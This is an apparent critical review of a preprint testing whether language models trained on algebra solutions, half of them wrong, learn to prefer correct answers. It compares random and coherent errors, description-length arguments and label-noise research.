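The table at the start of this section gives a rough idea of how much the models memorised. In the largest model, a family share of 59.0 per cent means that all the listed errors together have about 0.69 times the probability of the correct completion. A realized share of 77.6 per cent means that the one error in the corpus has about 0.29 times the probability of the correct completion. The error the model had read therefore gets about 42 per cent of the listed errors' combined probability. It would get 8 per cent if that probability were split evenly among twelve errors, and 100 per cent if the model had memorised it perfectly.

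The same calculation gives about 12, 15 and 19 per cent for the three smaller models. These are estimates from averages over slightly different sets of problems. The largest model has thus memorized far more of the specific errors than the others, and it concentrates more of its false probability on the particular error in each comparison. This explains why its realized share and pair accuracy are slightly lower than those of the 26-million-parameter model, even though its family share is much higher.

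So the 59.0 per cent comes from a model that has partly memorised its training text. Complete memorisation would bring its family share down to 50 per cent, since both solutions appear equally often. The preference may therefore last for only part of training. A model would fit the correct half of the corpus sooner because it can work out correct answers from a rule that it practises on thousands of problems, whereas it has to learn each random error separately.

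*Reason to Rote* (2025) shows this order in language models trained on addition sums such as 3012 + 2473, some with wrong answers. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answer to nearly all of the mislabelled training sums, although the training data never included those correct answers. They then began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end of training they reproduced these almost perfectly and still solved new sums correctly.

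In that experiment, a test on mislabelled training problems would have shown a strong preference for the truth at one point and almost none later. The denoising corpus differs because it includes the correct answer to every problem, but the result still suggests that the length of training could matter a good deal. Krestnikov's runs stop at 5,000 steps. Accuracy on the test problems levels off before then, but the model might still be memorising errors. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, also shrinks during the run, so the plateau doesn't prove that longer training would change nothing.

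A model could also reach 59 per cent without preferring correct answers to wrong ones, because the family share only includes errors that the generator can produce. Suppose a model gives the correct completion a probability of 0.5, the generator's errors 0.35 in total, and other wrong answers the remaining 0.15. Its family share is 0.5/0.85, or 58.8 per cent, even though it gives wrong answers half of its probability. Krestnikov points out that adding strings to the sum can only lower the share, which makes it a stricter test than a comparison with one error. For the same reason, including every wrong answer could lower it further.

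How much this matters depends on how well the model has learned which errors the generator makes. The calibration on models without false rules doesn't settle the question, because it measures probability that leaks onto the list, not probability that falls outside it. Sampling many answers from the model and counting the wrong ones would be a more direct check.

The best evidence on new problems comes from the later series of runs in which a hash keeps training and test problems separate. In these runs, an 86-million-parameter model has a family share of 45.5 per cent with random errors, so it does not show the preference that appears at this size on training problems. Only models with at least 418 million parameters score above 50 per cent.

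A score of 45.5 per cent doesn't rule out a weak preference, since the model may be worse at problems it has never read. On the standard corpus, the 86-million-parameter model scores 59.4 per cent, which suggests a preference. The test problems there come from a separate random seed, so most of them should be new to the model. But the generator can still produce the same problem from both seeds, whereas the hash split keeps training problems out of the test set. The hash split is therefore the cleaner test of generalisation, and on that test there is evidence of a preference only in larger models.

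### Larger models and a different architecture

The Qwen3-style model with 418 million parameters has a family share of 56.3 per cent with random errors and 49.7 per cent with coherent ones, so the contrast isn't limited to the GPT-2 design. The lack of a preference for correct answers over coherent errors is particularly clear, because 49.7 per cent is almost exactly what frequency matching predicts.

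The preference over random errors is no stronger than in the 86-million-parameter model, though the larger model has nearly five times as many parameters. This may reflect the different architecture, more complete memorisation, or a natural limit to the effect. The steep rise among the four smaller models on the denoising corpus shouldn't be extended to larger ones, because much of it seems to come from improving skill, and a model that already knows the algebra has less to gain.

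In the series with separate test problems, the model design also changes from GPT-2 to Qwen3 between 86 and 418 million parameters. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters could have shown which change mattered, but its result was inconclusive. Some larger models appear to prefer correct answers to random errors on new problems, but it is too early to attribute this to size.

### Comparison with research on wrong labels

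Machine-learning researchers have long studied a similar question with image classifiers, which assign pictures to fixed categories. They change some of the labels in the training data and test whether the classifier still learns the right categories. Krestnikov cites Zhang and colleagues' *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) for the finding that neural networks can memorise random labels. A network that fits its training data perfectly may therefore have learned nothing that applies to other data.

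Networks can also learn the right categories from data in which most labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one. Test accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. The networks needed more data than usual, but no one had to identify the wrong labels.

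This result follows from the same arithmetic as mass splitting and doesn't require a remarkable ability to find the truth. A hundred random labels give each of the ten digits about ten labels, and the clean example adds one to the correct digit. The correct label therefore leads every other by about 11 to 10, even though nearly 90 per cent of the labels are wrong. A classifier gets full credit if it ranks the correct label first, however little probability it gives that label.

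Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks can in theory reach the best possible accuracy despite random label errors, given enough data. With K categories, and wrong labels spread evenly over the other K − 1, this holds as long as the probability p of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. The correct label, with frequency 1 − p, is more common than each wrong label, with frequency p/(K − 1), exactly when p is below that limit.

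The same formula accounts for much of the contrast in pair accuracy. With one coherent false rule, the limit is one half, exactly the share of wrong solutions in the corpus. With twelve equally likely random errors, the limit is 12/13, or about 92 per cent, far above the corpus's share. The older results predict that a model will usually rank the correct answer above each random error, but they don't predict a family share above 50 per cent.

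Recent experiments compare random and systematic errors more directly, though mostly in image classification. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, reached 61.65 per cent accuracy with random label errors and 33.39 per cent with structured ones. The classifier still did reasonably well when the rate of structured errors was low.

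The paper explains this through the gradient, the direction in which each training example changes the parameters. Random errors push the parameters in many directions and largely cancel out, while structured errors push them in the same direction and teach the model a competing rule. This explanation is plausible and would apply to algebra too, but the accuracy figures alone don't confirm it, because structured errors can also make a wrong label more common than the right one for some categories. That would lower accuracy for the reason Priebe and colleagues' formula describes.

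PCAM, a set of medical tissue images, has only two categories, so wrong labels can't be split among several alternatives. In *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a model called BiomedCLIP labelled these images, and a second model learned from those labels. For comparison, the second model also learned from labels with errors placed at random. In both cases, 27.2 per cent of the labels were wrong. BiomedCLIP's errors lowered the second model's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by 0.09 to 0.11 compared with random errors.

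With random errors at that rate, the correct label remains the more common one for every kind of image. An automatic labeller repeats its mistakes on images that look alike, so the wrong label can be more common for some kinds. Systematic errors can therefore do more harm than random ones even when there is only one wrong answer. The result was reversed on NIH ChestX-ray14, a collection of chest X-rays with 15 categories, where BiomedCLIP's labels led to an AUC 0.027 to 0.044 higher than random errors did. This may be because a systematic mistake, such as confusing two related conditions, still carries some information about the image.

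*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) provides the closest comparison in a transformer trained on arithmetic. Its models learned from their own answers to problems with increasingly long numbers. They tolerated random replacement of up to 80 per cent of the answers. They performed worse when trained on their own answers than when trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. A model's own mistakes tend to follow a pattern, so further training can reinforce them.

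That experiment supports the practical conclusion that consistent errors are harder to overcome than random ones. But it measured answer accuracy, which has the same weakness as pair accuracy. It shows that correct answers can rank first when errors are random, but not whether total probability shifts from wrong answers to correct ones.

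## Whether compression explains the preference

Krestnikov originally proposed that models prefer correct answers to random errors because correct answers have a shorter description. If so, models should give correct answers more probability when a false system has a longer description, and less when it has a shorter one. Neither adding false rules nor lengthening a single rule had the expected effect. Making the errors easier to predict did, but the cause is still unclear.

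### The two-part code

A description length is the number of bits needed to specify something in an agreed code. Few predictors have short descriptions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. A short predictor that fits a large amount of data is therefore unlikely to fit it by accident. Under the minimum description length (MDL) rule, a learner chooses the shortest predictor consistent with the data.

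No rule that gives one answer per problem can be consistent with a corpus that contradicts itself. MDL handles this with a two-part code, which counts the bits for the model and the bits for everything the model fails to predict:

total length = L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the length of the model's description. L(D|M) is the length of the data once the receiver has the model, and it equals the summed training loss in bits. Including the rules of algebra makes L(M) longer but shortens L(D|M) on every correct solution, so with enough correct solutions the rules reduce the total, L(M) + L(D|M).

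Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 solutions, half of them wrong, and a sender wants to transmit the solutions to someone who already has the problems. The sender has to state the true rules and the procedure that produces the errors once each, and label every solution as correct or wrong, which takes 1 bit per solution. The sender also has to identify the answer in each wrong solution, and the number of bits this takes depends on how many wrong answers were possible. In the table, the possible wrong answers are assumed to be all different and equally likely.

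| Source of the wrong answers | Possible wrong answers per problem | Bits to identify one | Bits for 5,000 wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coherent rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rules, chosen at random | 2 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Ten rules, chosen at random | 10 | 3.32 | 16,610 |
| Random errors | 12 | 3.58 | 17,925 |

In general, n wrong solutions from N false rules take n log₂ N more bits to encode than n wrong solutions from one rule, plus a fixed number of bits to state the additional rules. Krestnikov draws three predictions from this reasoning. A model should favor correct answers over random errors, because each error adds to the description. It should favor neither the truth nor a single coherent false rule when both are equally frequent. It should favor the truth over several false rules, even though each is simple, because the description also has to specify which rule applies to which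 problem.

The results at 86 million parameters match the theory's predictions for random errors and for a single false rule. But those results prompted the theory, or at least fit several other theories too, so the prediction about several rules is a more useful test.

### From fewer bits to a preference

The argument from description length to preference is incomplete. In the example, the sender labels half of the solutions as wrong whatever the source of the errors, so the shortest code gives the label "wrong" a probability of 0.5 in every row of the table. With ten false rules, a wrong solution takes 1 bit for its label and 3.32 bits for the choice of rule, and the total of 4.32 bits corresponds to a probability of 0.05. Each wrong answer is one-tenth as likely as the correct one, but the ten wrong answers together still have a probability of 0.5.

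The extra n log₂ N bits are therefore mass splitting measured in different units, and they give no reason to expect a family share above 50 per cent.

An ideal compressor would give correct answers a probability above 50 per cent only if doing so saved bits elsewhere. A split of 59 to 41 adds 238 bits to the total loss over 10,000 solutions. Under the two-part code, this is worthwhile only if the model with that split is at least 238 bits shorter than a similar one that splits evenly. Two programs that differed only in the probability they stated would be almost the same length. An ideal compressor would therefore match the frequencies in the corpus, whichever kind of error the corpus contained.

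A neural network isn't an ideal compressor, and its training objective doesn't include L(M). *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) explains this for its own method, which directly minimises only the length of the encoded data. Any pressure towards a short model comes from implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to reach simple solutions even though the loss doesn't reward simplicity. This tendency might make a network favour a single rule of algebra over a scattered set of errors. But then the explanation depends on what networks learn easily, which can't be established by counting bits in the corpus. Krestnikov presents the three predictions as informal motivation for the experiments, not as theorems about trained networks.

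### Adding more false rules

In the multi-rule corpora, Krestnikov gave each type of problem a set of N false rules and chose one at random for each wrong solution. The first version of the preprint reported that pair accuracy rose steadily with N. The table below shows its results for the smallest model, including the average difference in loss per character between the wrong and the correct solution. The last column divides that difference by log₂ N.

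| False rules (N) | Pair accuracy | Difference in loss | Difference divided by log₂ N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | −0.0019 | not defined |
| 2 | 77.6% | 0.0152 | 0.0152 |
| 3 | 82.8% | 0.0213 | 0.0134 |
| 5 | 84.8% | 0.0293 | 0.0126 |
| 10 | 88.3% | 0.0440 | 0.0132 |

In the first version, Krestnikov took the rise in pair accuracy as evidence that the correct rules gain an advantage when the false system is harder to compress. Krestnikov had already rebuilt the experiment because an initial analysis tested the multi-rule models on errors from a single rule, which exaggerated the effect. The rebuilt test used errors from each model's own set of rules, but it still compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time.

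The loss figures fit mass splitting closely. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give each wrong solution 1/N of the probability of the correct one, so the difference in total loss would be proportional to log N. Dividing by solution length wouldn't change this much, since the solutions are similar in length. As expected, the last column of the table is nearly constant for three or more rules. A small preference could still be present, but it isn't needed to explain the trend.

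This account also fits the comparison with random errors better. The first version treated random errors as the limiting case of infinitely many rules, yet ten rules gave a higher pair accuracy than random errors (88.3 against 83.1 per cent). Ten rules can split the probability among more wrong completions than the random-error generator, which averages only about 5.5 per problem.

The latest version also reports the family share, which is the correct completion's share of the probability when all the false completions are counted together. As N goes from 1 to 10, pair accuracy rises from 47.0 to 90.1 per cent, but the family share falls from 47.9 to 38.7 per cent. If the ten rules give ten different answers, a family share of 38.7 per cent leaves an average of about 6.1 per cent for each wrong answer. The correct answer is then more than six times as likely as the average wrong answer, even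 though the wrong answers together have most of the probability.

This contradicts the prediction that models should favor correct answers more as the false system becomes harder to describe. But it doesn't show that the models came to prefer errors, because adding rules could lower the family share in two other ways. The model trains on fewer examples of each rule, and a model with limited skill can spread probability over more false completions. Krestnikov now describes the multi-rule experiment as a negative control rather than as evidence for a mechanism.

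### Lengthening one false rule

Adding rules makes the false system longer, but it also makes the wrong answers less predictable. A second series of corpora, which Krestnikov calls a ladder, was meant to change its length more directly. Each corpus uses one false rule with a stored list of 1 to 64 constants. A longer list takes more bits to write down, so if the description-length argument is right, correct answers should gain probability at each step.

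For the 86-million-parameter model, the family share falls from 55.6 per cent with one constant to 51.3 per cent with 64. The realized share, which compares the correct answer only with the wrong one in the corpus, rises from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent, which would look like the predicted gain if considered alone. The two scores are equal with one constant because such a rule gives only one wrong answer.

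The family share and the realized share diverge because the model only partly learns which constant goes with which problem. With 64 constants, the family share implies that all the listed wrong answers together have 0.95 times the probability of the correct one, while the realized share implies that the wrong answer in the corpus has 0.39 times that probability. The wrong answer in the corpus therefore gets about 41 per cent of the probability on the listed wrong answers, a rough figure because it comes from averages over many problems. An even split among the 64 would give it 1.6 per cent, and learning the assignment completely would give it 100 per cent. The rest of the probability goes to the answers from other constants, which the realized share leaves out.

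An ideal compressor wouldn't prefer the truth here either. Sixty-four constants of a few digits each take several hundred bits, and the model needs to store them only once. If the model could infer which constant applied, the list would save more bits over thousands of wrong solutions than it takes to store. The family share of 51.3 per cent fits an almost even split better than a preference that grows with the length of the false rule.

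The result for the rule with one constant, at the bottom of the ladder, is harder to explain. This rule is fully coherent, since it gives one predictable wrong answer to each problem. The second prediction is that it should tie with the truth, as the false rules in the main experiment roughly do. But models of every size give its answers less probability than the correct ones. Mass splitting can't be the reason, because each problem has only one false answer. Leakage and lack of skill are also unlikely explanations, because both lower the correct answer's share.

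This false rule may lose to the true one because it takes more bits, whereas a false rule such as a(b + c) = ab + c takes fewer. But in the rest of the ladder, longer lists of constants reduced the correct answers' advantage, which counts against this explanation. The wrong answers might also be longer strings, which would lower their probability regardless of truth. Or it may be harder for a network to use a stored constant than to leave out a term. Whatever the cause, a coherent false rule won't necessarily tie with the correct one, and the near-ties in the main experiment may depend on which false rules it used.

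### Measuring compressibility with gzip

All of these arguments use estimates of description length that come from reasoning about rules. Measuring description length is difficult. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that no general method can compute a text's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of its shortest possible description. A file compressor gives only an upper limit, because a better compressor might produce a smaller file.

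Krestnikov used gzip to compress the correct and wrong solutions separately in nine experimental conditions, then compared the difference in compressibility with the smallest model's pair accuracy. Pair accuracy tended to be higher in conditions where the wrong solutions compressed less well. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, was 0.67. This is weak evidence because there were only nine conditions. The p-value is 0.05 by an approximate method and 0.06 by an exact one, and Krestnikov doesn't treat the result as significant.

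Even a stronger correlation would be weak evidence about the mechanism. When the corpus contains more kinds of wrong answer, the wrong solutions are harder for gzip to compress, and mass splitting also raises pair accuracy. The variety of wrong answers could therefore produce the correlation even if models have no preference for compressible text.

Some individual conditions also fit the compression explanation poorly. In an experiment with English sentences about a small invented world, random errors raised the compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size) by 0.0146. Ten false rules in mathematics raised it by only about half as much, 0.0076, yet pair accuracy was 88.3 per cent for the ten rules and 57.7 per cent for the invented world.

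Gzip is also a poor substitute for a model that can learn algebra. It saves space mainly by finding strings of characters that have appeared before. It can compress the repeated wording of the solutions, but it can't infer that 42 follows from 6 × 7, or that 36 follows from a false rule of multiplication. Gzip can therefore compress two systems almost equally well even when one of them is much easier for a neural network to learn.

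### Errors that a model could learn to predict

Krestnikov's most informative later test replaces the random choice of error with a selector that a model could learn. The selector uses one digit of the problem, or two or three in harder versions, to look up the error in a fixed table. A model that learned the table could predict the wrong answer from the problem, much as it can with one coherent rule.

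Tables indexed by one, two or three decimal digits have 10, 100 and 1,000 entries. If each entry specified one of eight errors, it would take 3 bits, and the tables would take 30, 300 and 3,000 bits. Identifying 5,000 errors drawn at random from the same eight would take 15,000 bits. Eight is only an illustration, but the order is the same for other numbers. The description-length account therefore suggests that correct answers should do best against random errors and lose their advantage as the selector gets simpler.

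Krestnikov ran this control on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. At 474 million parameters, the results follow roughly the expected order:

| How the corpus chooses the error | Family share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| Three-digit selector | 48.8% |
| Two-digit selector | 49.2% |
| One-digit selector | 43.4% |

Because these are family shares, mass splitting can't explain the drop of 11.5 percentage points from random errors to the one-digit selector. The difference between the two harder selectors is too small to matter much.

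But the description-length account predicts a tie when the errors become easy to describe, and the family share of 43.4 per cent is well below the frequency-matching null of 50 per cent. If the one-digit table were as easy to learn as a single coherent rule, the result should be close to the 49.7 per cent that the 418-million-parameter model scored with coherent errors.

One reading is that the model shifts probability to the false system once it can predict that system's answers. This would support a link between predictability and preference, though the shift goes further than the theory requires. The other is that the selector makes the model less confident in the correct answer, perhaps because learning the table interferes with learning algebra. Probability would then move to wrong answers in general rather than to the false system's answers in particular.

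The score against the selected error alone helps a little in choosing between them. With the one-digit selector, the correct answer has 65.1 per cent of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the table selects. It loses only when the other possible errors are included. If the model had learned the table perfectly, those other errors would have almost no probability.

In the random-error condition, the same figures give the listed errors together roughly 0.82 times the probability of the correct answer. With the one-digit selector, the error that the table selects has roughly 0.54 times the probability of the correct answer, and the unselected errors together have roughly 0.77 times. The unselected errors have thus kept most of their probability relative to the correct answer, and the selected error's probability comes in addition to theirs. This looks more like a shift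 towards the selected error than a general loss of confidence. But a model that had simply learned the table would have taken that probability from the unselected errors and left the correct answer's share unchanged.

This breakdown can't settle the matter, because the conditions don't use matched problems. Some problems are easier than others and allow fewer wrong answers, so part of the 11.5-point difference could come from the choice of problems. Krestnikov acknowledges this limitation, says the source of the score below 50 per cent is unresolved, and offers compression only as an interpretation of the result. The replications with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters ran for only 0.44 epochs, so the models read less than half of their training text, and none of it more than once. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation at those sizes, but the models may also have been far from fully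 trained.

A rerun could separate the two readings by using the same problems and possible errors in every condition. The table would choose the errors in one corpus and a random shuffle would assign them in the other, with each error equally frequent in both. The experimenter could then record the probabilities of the correct answer, the selected error and the unselected errors, not just their ratios. If probability moved from the correct answer to the selected error, the model would be favouring the predictable false system. If it moved to unselected errors or to strings outside the list, the table would be making the model less certain.

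### Theories of language models as compressors

Several theories that treat language model training as a form of compression might still seem to support the explanation. The most ambitious involve Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It assigns every computer program whose output begins with the text seen so far a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight, so short programs dominate the prediction. No computer can carry out the full calculation.

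Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that ordinary training approximates this ideal. They construct a program that reproduces a text using a trained language model and an arithmetic-coded version of the text. Lowering the model's loss shortens the coded text and therefore the program. The first version of Krestnikov's preprint cited this work as part of its theoretical foundation.

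In their construction, Wan and Mei treat the trained parameters as part of the machine that runs the program, so the parameters don't count towards the program's length. That length is then essentially L(D|M), the part of the two-part code that training already minimises. Their argument therefore gives no reason to think that training favours a model with a short L(M), which is the part that would have to produce a preference for one rule system over another.

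Even a perfect Solomonoff predictor would not keep preferring correct answers on a corpus in which half the answers are wrong. Wan and Mei rely on a theorem that the predictor's predictions converge to the distribution that generated the text. If that distribution gives correct answers half of the probability, the predictor will eventually do so too. It can make errors before then, but the theorem limits their total, and the limit grows with the number of bits needed to describe the distribution. A preference for simple answers could therefore appear early and then fade.

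In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the comparison with Solomonoff induction more directly. They argue that next-token training fits the conditional probabilities in the data, and that its objective does not weight programs by length. They also tested 26 versions of existing language models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, on digit sequences produced by a known collection of programs.

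The benchmark was a simple code that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. For a mixture of programs that gave this code a weight of one tenth, the limit on how much worse it could do than the code was log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, the best language model was 4.5 bits worse than the code and the median model was 36.5 bits worse. Over 256 symbols, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, as it would for a mixture that gave the code a smaller weight.

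These results make it hard to argue that current models closely approximate Solomonoff induction, though they don't rule out a weaker bias towards simple patterns. They show how trained models continue a sequence in their input, not which answers a model learns from contradictory training data. Zenil and colleagues advocate a different approach to machine learning, based on explicit programs and rules, so their broader conclusions deserve more caution than their measurements.

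Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, use the two-part code in a way that fits the algebra experiments better. They ask which patterns a model should store when its capacity is limited. Storing frequent patterns saves the most bits, so the model learns syntax first, then common facts, then rare ones. In their experiments on synthetic facts with very unequal frequencies, small models learned only the most common facts. The models failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, which depended on model size, even when those facts appeared many times in training.

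On this account, a model with limited capacity should learn the rules of algebra before it memorises random errors. A coherent false rule recurs as often as the true one, so the model should learn both at about the same time. The account explains the contrast between random and coherent errors by how often each pattern recurs, without giving truth any special role.

However, compression doesn't explain a family share above 50 per cent. In Pan and colleagues' account, whatever the model hasn't stored goes into the data part of the code, where matching the corpus's frequencies still gives the lowest loss. Their theory accounts well for a model that learns algebra from a noisy corpus, but it has no term that would make the model underestimate how often the corpus is wrong.

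*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers the most promising defence, because its theory predicts when a more accurate solution should replace a simple one. The theory scores a model by adding L(M) to the number of training examples multiplied by the average excess loss per example, and lower scores are better. The first term is fixed while the second grows with the dataset, so a simple but inaccurate model can have the best score on a small dataset but not on a large one.

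They tested this with networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit in an image was below or above five. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its colour was an easy, less reliable clue. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. In other versions, small patterns at the edge of the image predicted the answer better than shape did but took more examples to learn, and the networks switched to them only on still larger datasets. The dataset sizes the theory predicted for these switches had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes.

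Marty and colleagues provide much better evidence for a compression account than a correlation with gzip does, because they measure complexity by how a network learns. Their method, prequential coding, trains a network on part of the data, records its loss on the next part, and repeats this as the training set grows. The model's description length is the total excess loss before the network reaches its final performance, so a model is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The evidence comes from a single artificial image task. The theory also assumes that each candidate model relies on only one feature, but the networks moved between features gradually.

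This measure changes the role of random errors in algebra, because they add mostly to the data term, which the model can't reduce by favouring correct answers. The errors are unpredictable, but a network doesn't need many examples to learn that wrong answers are spread over a few plausible slips, and further examples can't help it predict the next one. If a preference for correct answers does come from ease of learning, it would have to arise because the network learns the correct rule before it learns how much probability to leave for errors.

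That would make the preference temporary. If a split of 59 to 41 saved 238 bits in the model's description, the saving would offset the extra bits needed to encode 10,000 solutions. On 100,000 solutions, the same saving would offset a split of only about 53 to 47. The theory predicts that the preference weakens as the corpus grows, provided the models train long enough to use the additional data. Krestnikov's main comparison keeps the number of problems and training steps fixed, so it can't show whether this happens. Training the same model on 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 problems, and measuring the family share on new problems each time, would test the prediction directly.

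## How the share of correct examples changes the outcome

Most of Krestnikov's corpora contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so frequency cannot explain a preference for either. The first version of the preprint also reported that small models still favoured correct answers when nine out of ten solutions were wrong, but the measurements behind that claim do not support it. A later test, with up to four solutions containing random errors for every correct one, is better evidence that the preference can persist when wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

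### When random errors are in the majority

For the first version, Krestnikov trained the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, on standard corpora in which the share of correct solutions ranged from 50 down to 10 per cent. All the incorrect solutions had random errors. A positive difference in whole-file loss means the model favours the correct solutions.

| Correct solutions | Pair accuracy, first version | Pair accuracy, re-evaluated | Difference in whole-file loss, first version |
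|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 79.5% | +0.0115 |
| 40% | 79% | not available | +0.0089 |
| 30% | 75% | not available | +0.0064 |
| 20% | 69% | 63.8% (one run) | +0.0033 |
| 10% | 67% | 59.9% | −0.0016 |

When 10 per cent of the examples were correct, the model predicted the incorrect file slightly better but still favoured the correct completion in 67 per cent of pairs. Krestnikov concluded at the time that the greater frequency of incorrect examples had skewed the averages, while correct solutions kept a structural advantage. He reported a p-value below 10⁻⁸⁸ for the pairs, but this was for a difference from 50 per cent, which is the wrong baseline for random errors.

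The later re-evaluation found lower pair accuracy at every share of correct examples it covered. It has no figures for the runs with 40 and 30 per cent correct examples, because no evaluation files survive from them.

Even the lower figure of 59.9 per cent can't establish a preference, because the probability of a wrong answer may be split among many false completions. Suppose that 10 per cent of solutions are correct and that each problem has M equally likely false completions. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct completion a probability of 0.1 and each false one 0.9/M, so the correct one wins the comparison once M exceeds 9. With ten false completions, each has a probability of 0.09, and the correct answer wins every pair even though wrong answers together hold 90 per cent of the probability.

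When the correct share is higher, fewer different false completions are needed for the correct answer to be the most common; at 20 per cent correct, five are needed. The number of possible errors varies from problem to problem. As the correct share falls, more problems have too few possible errors for the correct answer to be the most common, so a model with no preference for correct answers would show a gradual decline in pair accuracy much like the one in the table. For this reason, Krestnikov no longer claims a preference for correct answers when they are in the minority.

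The model may still have a weak preference for correct answers. If the standard corpus's average of about 5.5 false completions per problem holds for the test problems, at most half of them can have ten or more. A model that only matched frequencies should then favour the correct answer in no more than about half of the pairs when 10 per cent of the training examples are correct. The re-evaluated score is ten points higher, but the model's size could also explain the gap. It is the smallest in the series, and small models spread some probability over wrong answers that the generator can't produce, which leaves less for the particular error in each pair. A family share would be more informative, but only pair accuracy is available for this corpus.

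The average margins help to explain the decline. The margin is the wrong completion's average loss per character minus the correct one's. If a model matches the frequencies in its training data, the correct completion is qM/(1 − q) times as likely as each false one, where q is the share of correct examples and M is the number of equally common false completions. Lowering q from 50 to 10 per cent divides this ratio by nine, whatever M is. The completions are about 81 characters long, so the margin should fall by ln(9)/81, or about 0.027. The expected values below start from the measured margin at 50 per cent.

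| Correct solutions | Fewest equally likely errors for the correct answer to win | Measured margin | Margin expected from frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.017 | 0.021 |

The measured margins fall slightly faster than the expected ones. If models had resisted the growing majority of errors, the margins would have fallen more slowly. A constant mild preference would also fit the results, since it would raise every margin by the same amount, but the results can be explained without one.

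The change of sign in whole-file loss is less meaningful than it first appeared, because it depends on how one measures the loss. The first version placed a tipping point between 10 and 20 per cent correct and described it as the point where frequency overcomes compression. Those losses came from randomly chosen windows of text. When Krestnikov scored the examples by a fixed procedure instead, the difference was +0.0157 at 50 per cent correct and +0.0025 at 10 per cent, so it never turned negative. The drop between the two shares was almost the same under both procedures (0.0131 and 0.0132), so the effect of frequency is stable.

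### When one false rule is in the majority

Mass splitting can't protect the correct answer from coherent errors. Krestnikov trained the smallest model on coherent errors at four different shares, and pair accuracy fell quickly.

| Correct solutions | Pair accuracy | Measured margin | False solutions per correct one in the corpus | How many times as likely the model makes the false completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
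| 50% | 47.2% | −0.002 | 1 | about 1.2 |
| 40% | 27.8% | −0.009 | 1.5 | about 2.2 |
| 30% | 14.7% | −0.019 | 2.3 | about 5.3 |
| 20% | 9.6% | −0.033 | 4 | about 18 |

The model learns the majority answer even when the minority answer is true, so training doesn't always filter out errors. If most of the documents that answer a question apply the same mistaken rule, a model trained on them will probably repeat the mistake.

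Pair accuracy can overstate the majority's advantage. A model that gave the correct answer 40 per cent of the probability and the false answer 60 per cent on every problem would score zero, the same as a model that gave the correct answer no probability. The latest version subtracts pair accuracy from 100 and lists the result as "False pref.", which is 90.4 per cent when 20 per cent of the examples are correct. This is the share of problems on which the false completion ranks higher, not the share of probability the model gives to false answers.

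The measured pair accuracies are above zero because the model's probabilities vary between problems, so in some pairs the correct answer gets the higher probability by chance. They don't show that the model tends to favor correct answers when most of its training examples are incorrect.

The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the ratio between the probabilities of the two completions. It is the margin multiplied by the average completion length of 88 characters, then converted from a logarithm. When 20 per cent of the solutions in the corpus are correct, the false completion is typically about 18 times as likely as the correct one, although false solutions are only four times as common. So the model seems to favour the majority more than it would if it matched the frequencies in the corpus.

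One possible reason is that a false rule affects about three steps per solution. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would choose a rule at the first of these steps and then keep using it. A small model may partly repeat the choice at later steps. Two independent choices at odds of 4 to 1 give combined odds of 16 to 1, close to the estimate of 18. The other rows fit as well, since the squares of 1.5 and 2.3 are about 2.3 and 5.3. Random errors usually corrupt only one step, and their margins stayed much closer to what frequency predicts. This explanation is a guess from averages, and a larger model might keep better track of which rule a solution is following.

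### Several random errors for each correct solution

Lowering the correct share of a standard corpus replaces correct solutions with wrong ones, so the model trains on less correct algebra as well as more errors. A corpus of 200,000 problems has 100,000 correct solutions at a share of 50 per cent but only 20,000 at 10 per cent.

The denoising corpora avoid this by always containing 5,000 correct solutions. Krestnikov lowers the correct share by pairing each correct solution with K = 1, 2 or 4 random errors.

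The original runs measured pair accuracy, which for the 86-million-parameter model fell from 85.2 per cent with one error per problem to 75.2 with two and 65.8 with four. With four errors, moving from 26 to 86 million parameters brought no improvement, and the retitled version concluded that additional capacity could not overcome that much noise. But mass splitting makes pair accuracy particularly hard to interpret here. With four errors, a model with no preference would score about 50 per cent if it had memorised all four, but 100 per cent if it spread the same total probability evenly over eight possible errors.

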